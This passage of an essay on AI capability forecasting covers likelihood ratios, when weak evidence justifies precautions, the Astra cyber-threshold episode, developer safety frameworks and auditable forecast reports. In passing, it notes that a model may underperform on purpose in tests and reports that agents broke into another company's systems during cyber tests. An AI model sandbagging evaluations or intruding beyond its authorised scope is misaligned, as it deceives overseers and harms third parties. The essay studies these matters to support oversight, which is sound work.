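I think the critics of R v T are right to defend the likelihood ratio, but the court was right to worry about the data behind it. A forecaster who calls rising log-likelihoods "concerning" relies on a belief about how often they rise before failures, and it is better to state that belief as a ratio that others can challenge. The forecaster should also report how much the ratio depends on their own choices. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that even professional statisticians can't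 identify one model as the authoritative way to turn data into a ratio. They propose reporting the range of ratios that different reasonable models produce. A capability forecaster would vary the cut-off for what counts as a rise, the set of tasks and the size of the largest small model, and report the lowest and highest ratios.

The Regulator's rules offer a practical compromise by tying precision to the available data. An expert with a large, relevant data set reports the ratio to one or two significant figures. An expert whose data are limited but open to inspection gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred". An expert relying on experience alone uses words instead of a number and says that other experts may disagree. ENFSI is stricter when the expert has no basis for a ratio, and says that the finding then cannot be evaluated.

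Under these rules, a record like the invented one would justify saying that a rising margin is between one and ten times as probable before success as before failure, or at most slightly more than ten times. A forecaster who has only the published cases is like the expert with experience alone. That forecaster can reasonably say that two working browser exploits in several hundred attempts looked like a bad sign, but should add that nobody has counted how often such signs prove false.

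## What a forecast of a given strength can justify

Weak evidence is often enough to justify a precaution if the burden of taking it is small compared with the harm it would prevent. A developer who waits for strong evidence may lose the time that the forecast was meant to provide. A forecast can therefore justify some precautions and not others, depending on how burdensome they are and how probable the danger is.

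### Weighing a needless precaution against a missed danger

Suppose taking a needless precaution does one unit of harm, and skipping a necessary one does 20. If the dangerous ability arrives with probability p, skipping the precaution does 20p units of harm on average, and taking it does 1 − p. The precaution is worth taking when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21, about 5%. If skipping a necessary precaution does R times as much harm as taking a needless one, the threshold is 1/(R + 1).

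The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how far the threshold moves with the cost of the step.

| Step | R | Take the step above |
|---|---|---|
| Run the dangerous-capability tests monthly instead of quarterly | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Start building safeguards before training the next model | 100 | 1% |
| Tighten security and restrict access | 20 | 5% |
| Halt training for several months | 2 | 33% |

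Under the same rule, if the probability was 1% before the signal, the signal needs a likelihood ratio of about 5 to justify tightening security and about 50 to justify halting training. A rising answer margin, which has a ratio of 6 in the invented record of 100 tasks, would be just enough for tighter security, since it raises the probability to 5.7%. Even a record of 60 failures without one false alarm could establish a ratio of only about 20, too low to justify halting training. If the probability was already 10%, tighter security would be worthwhile without any signal.

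R depends on how much harm the step would prevent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. If so, a unilateral pause prevents less harm, and a developer needs a higher probability to justify it. The argument is weaker for less burdensome steps, such as more frequent testing.

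The result also depends on who does the calculation, because the developer pays for the precaution while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. A company that counts only its own losses might set R at 2 where the public would set it at 20, and would then wait to act until the probability reached 33% instead of 5%.

Anyone who follows the rule will raise many false alarms. Of the precautions a developer takes at a probability of exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 will prove unnecessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a goal of tests with both high precision (most alarms are right) and high recall (the tests catch most real dangers). These goals conflict for early warnings, because a developer who wants most alarms to be right has to wait for probabilities far above 5%.

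### Acting on preliminary evidence

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Preliminary tests and expert assessments suggested that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet the new requirements.

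OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the warning about Astra and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. It restarted a large reinforcement learning run on August 28, according to JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

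On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The early steps would have been defensible even if the later tests had shown that it didn't, since a rule of acting at a 5% probability allows for many false alarms. But "cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 2% or 60%, so outsiders can't tell which rule OpenAI was following. The evidence also came from testing Astra itself, which gave OpenAI a few weeks' warning. Getting a warning from smaller models before the larger model exists is much harder.

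### What current rules ask of early signals

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit provision for early warning. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk, and sets lower "alert thresholds". An alert is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is and prepares a response, which usually includes additional safeguards. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

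The size of the safety margin should depend on the rate of progress. Suppose the dangerous level is cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and full assessments are six months apart. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, the alert threshold has to be about 12 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the threshold has to be about 8 hours. At that faster rate, a model just under a 12-hour threshold would set off no alert, but the developer's models would reach the dangerous level about three and a half months later, before the next assessment.

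Google DeepMind may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious, but it lets the company dismiss an alert it would rather not act on. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

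OpenAI's framework uses "indicative thresholds", which are test scores that the company chooses in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous. If a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before making a formal decision. Waiting until a crossing is "likely" seems too late for such a small step, which a 1% probability would justify according to the table above. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more cautious, and describes treating models as over a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the first of these documents.

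Anthropic has moved away from fixed margins. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under existing protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. One threshold does involve a forecast. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained so far without much help from AI.

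The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for forecasts most directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A distribution is more useful, because a range such as "2027 to 2030" can't be scored unless the developer also gives its probability.

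Companies may base these estimates partly on joint forecasts. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a European Commission taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. A template framework from METR (2025) has a section for timelines to higher tiers. OpenAI's public summary of its framework lists no such section in its contents, though the full version may have one.

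None of these early-warning provisions names a likelihood measure or sets a numerical standard of proof. The limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November are still a proposal. The closest thing to official recognition is in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It lists perplexity on scientific or technical text as an indicator that developers can track during training, before ordinary benchmarks are informative. The Forum also warns that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from gains on particular benchmarks. It advises developers to treat an unusual jump as a reason for more tests, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

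### Why a flat signal is weak reassurance

A rise in the probability of correct answers can justify a closer look, even if such signals are often wrong. A flat trend is harder to use because the test may have missed the ability. The prompt may have been poor, or the model may have given a higher probability to a correct solution that the tester hadn't written down. Later training may also add an ability that the pretrained model showed no sign of.

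Suppose a test has a 20% chance of hiding the signal in a model family that will later succeed. The ratio for a flat signal then can't be lower than 0.2, even if the signal is flat before every failure. With a ratio of 0.2, a flat signal lowers a 10% probability of success to 2.2%. That is a good reason not to tighten security yet, but it is still above the 1% threshold for building safeguards, so the developer should start building them.

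Repeating the same test doesn't help much, because the same poor prompt will hide the ability every time. It helps more to add a different method. If that method also has a 20% chance of missing the signal, independently of the first, flat results from both methods lower the probability to 0.4%. Testers can estimate the chance of a miss by running the whole procedure on older models and checking how often it shows no signal for abilities that later models acquired.

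OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends more tests when scores are unexpectedly low, since the set-up may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Low scores are more reassuring when the test measures a skill that the dangerous task requires. If a model can't tell a working exploit from a broken one, even with good prompts and training on examples, it is unlikely to be able to write a working exploit. Passing the same test would be much weaker evidence that it can, because recognising a working exploit is easier than writing one.

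### A report that others can check

A forecast report should let someone who distrusts the forecaster repeat the reasoning and find any mistakes. The example below uses invented numbers and the kind of target described at the start.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and date | By June 30, 2027, a named company's next flagship model, after all its training, takes control of at least 25 of 50 unfamiliar test networks. It has ten hours per attempt and succeeds in at least nine of ten attempts on each network counted |
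| Measure | The average answer margin between the correct next step and a plausible wrong one, on 200 unpublished intrusion problems |
| Models used | Four pretrained models with 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and the same mixture of text. Their margins are −3.0, −2.4, −1.8 and −1.3 |
| Extrapolation | A straight line against the logarithm of size gives a margin of about −0.1 for the planned model, which has 243 billion parameters |
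| Back-test | A line fitted to the three smallest models predicted −1.2 for the fourth, which scored −1.3 |
| Evidential ratio | 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6. In past families, a similar rise came before 12 of 20 successes and 8 of 40 failures on long tasks with tools |
| Baseline | 4%, from release dates and public benchmark scores |
| Forecast | 11%, with a range of 6% to 20% |
| What would refute it | An 81-billion-parameter model with a margin no better than −1.3 would refute the extrapolation |

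The forecast of 11% comes from multiplying the baseline odds, 4 to 96, by the ratio of 3. This is valid only if the margin provides information that the public benchmarks don't, because otherwise the forecaster counts the same progress twice. The past cases should therefore have had similar baseline forecasts.

With the thresholds in the first table, 11% is high enough to justify tighter security but far too low to justify a halt. The baseline of 4% would fall just short of justifying tighter security. Every value from 6% to 20% leads to the same two decisions, so the developer doesn't need a more precise ratio before acting, although an error in the baseline could still change them.

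The report also states its limitations. It forecasts across a ninefold increase in model size, but the back-test covers only a threefold increase. The range for the ratio reflects only the small number of past cases, not the possibility that new training methods will change the relation. The report uses the margin only to establish that the signal rose. It doesn't use the margin's value to calculate the final probability, because nobody has data for converting a margin of −0.1 into a rate of successful break-ins.

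One outcome can't refute a probability of 11%, because the forecast allows for the flagship to either fail or succeed. The report is therefore most useful as one of many that the forecaster registers in advance and publishes whatever the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers already write down their methods and scoring rules before an assessment, but that they often discover flaws in a test only while running it. Keeping a dated list of changes would let them fix these flaws openly.

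### Who can check it

For leading closed models, usually only the developer can fill in most of this report. An outsider would need the record of past successes and failures, as well as the probabilities from the pretrained models, including the small ones the company never releases. Access to the released model is a poor substitute because its probabilities reflect later training, including training to refuse.

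In a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce the risk if auditors had suitable access. 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. However, the question was about existing models, and auditing a forecast requires earlier access.

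Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, and they publish their criticisms. A full review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one. Anthropic promises reviewers the report and some answers to their questions, but not the model's probabilities. They could criticise a forecast's reasoning but would have to accept its measurements without checking them.

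A developer could allow a better check without handing over any model files. The auditor would write new test problems, and the developer would run them through its pretrained models under the auditor's supervision and return only the log-likelihoods of the answers. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed it. On the target date, the developer would publish the forecast so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint. A developer could still register ten forecasts and reveal only the best, so the auditor has to keep a list of every forecast registered.

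### What to keep out of the public version

Some of the evidence behind a forecast could help an attacker. Correct reference solutions are the most obvious hazard. A list of tasks on which an open model has nearly succeeded is also risky, because attackers could learn from it where a little fine-tuning might be enough for the model to succeed. The public version of the forecast can usually give the target, date, general method, back-test and final probability safely. The test problems, reference solutions and results for each task should go only to auditors and the relevant government agencies.

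Secrecy also makes it easier to hide a poor forecast. Anthropic's policy lets it remove details for public safety, but it must disclose each removal, and outside reviewers judge whether the removals were reasonable. The same rule would suit forecasts. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards don't address. Reaching an alert threshold doesn't trigger this notice, so a government could first hear of the danger after the time when a forecast would have been most useful.
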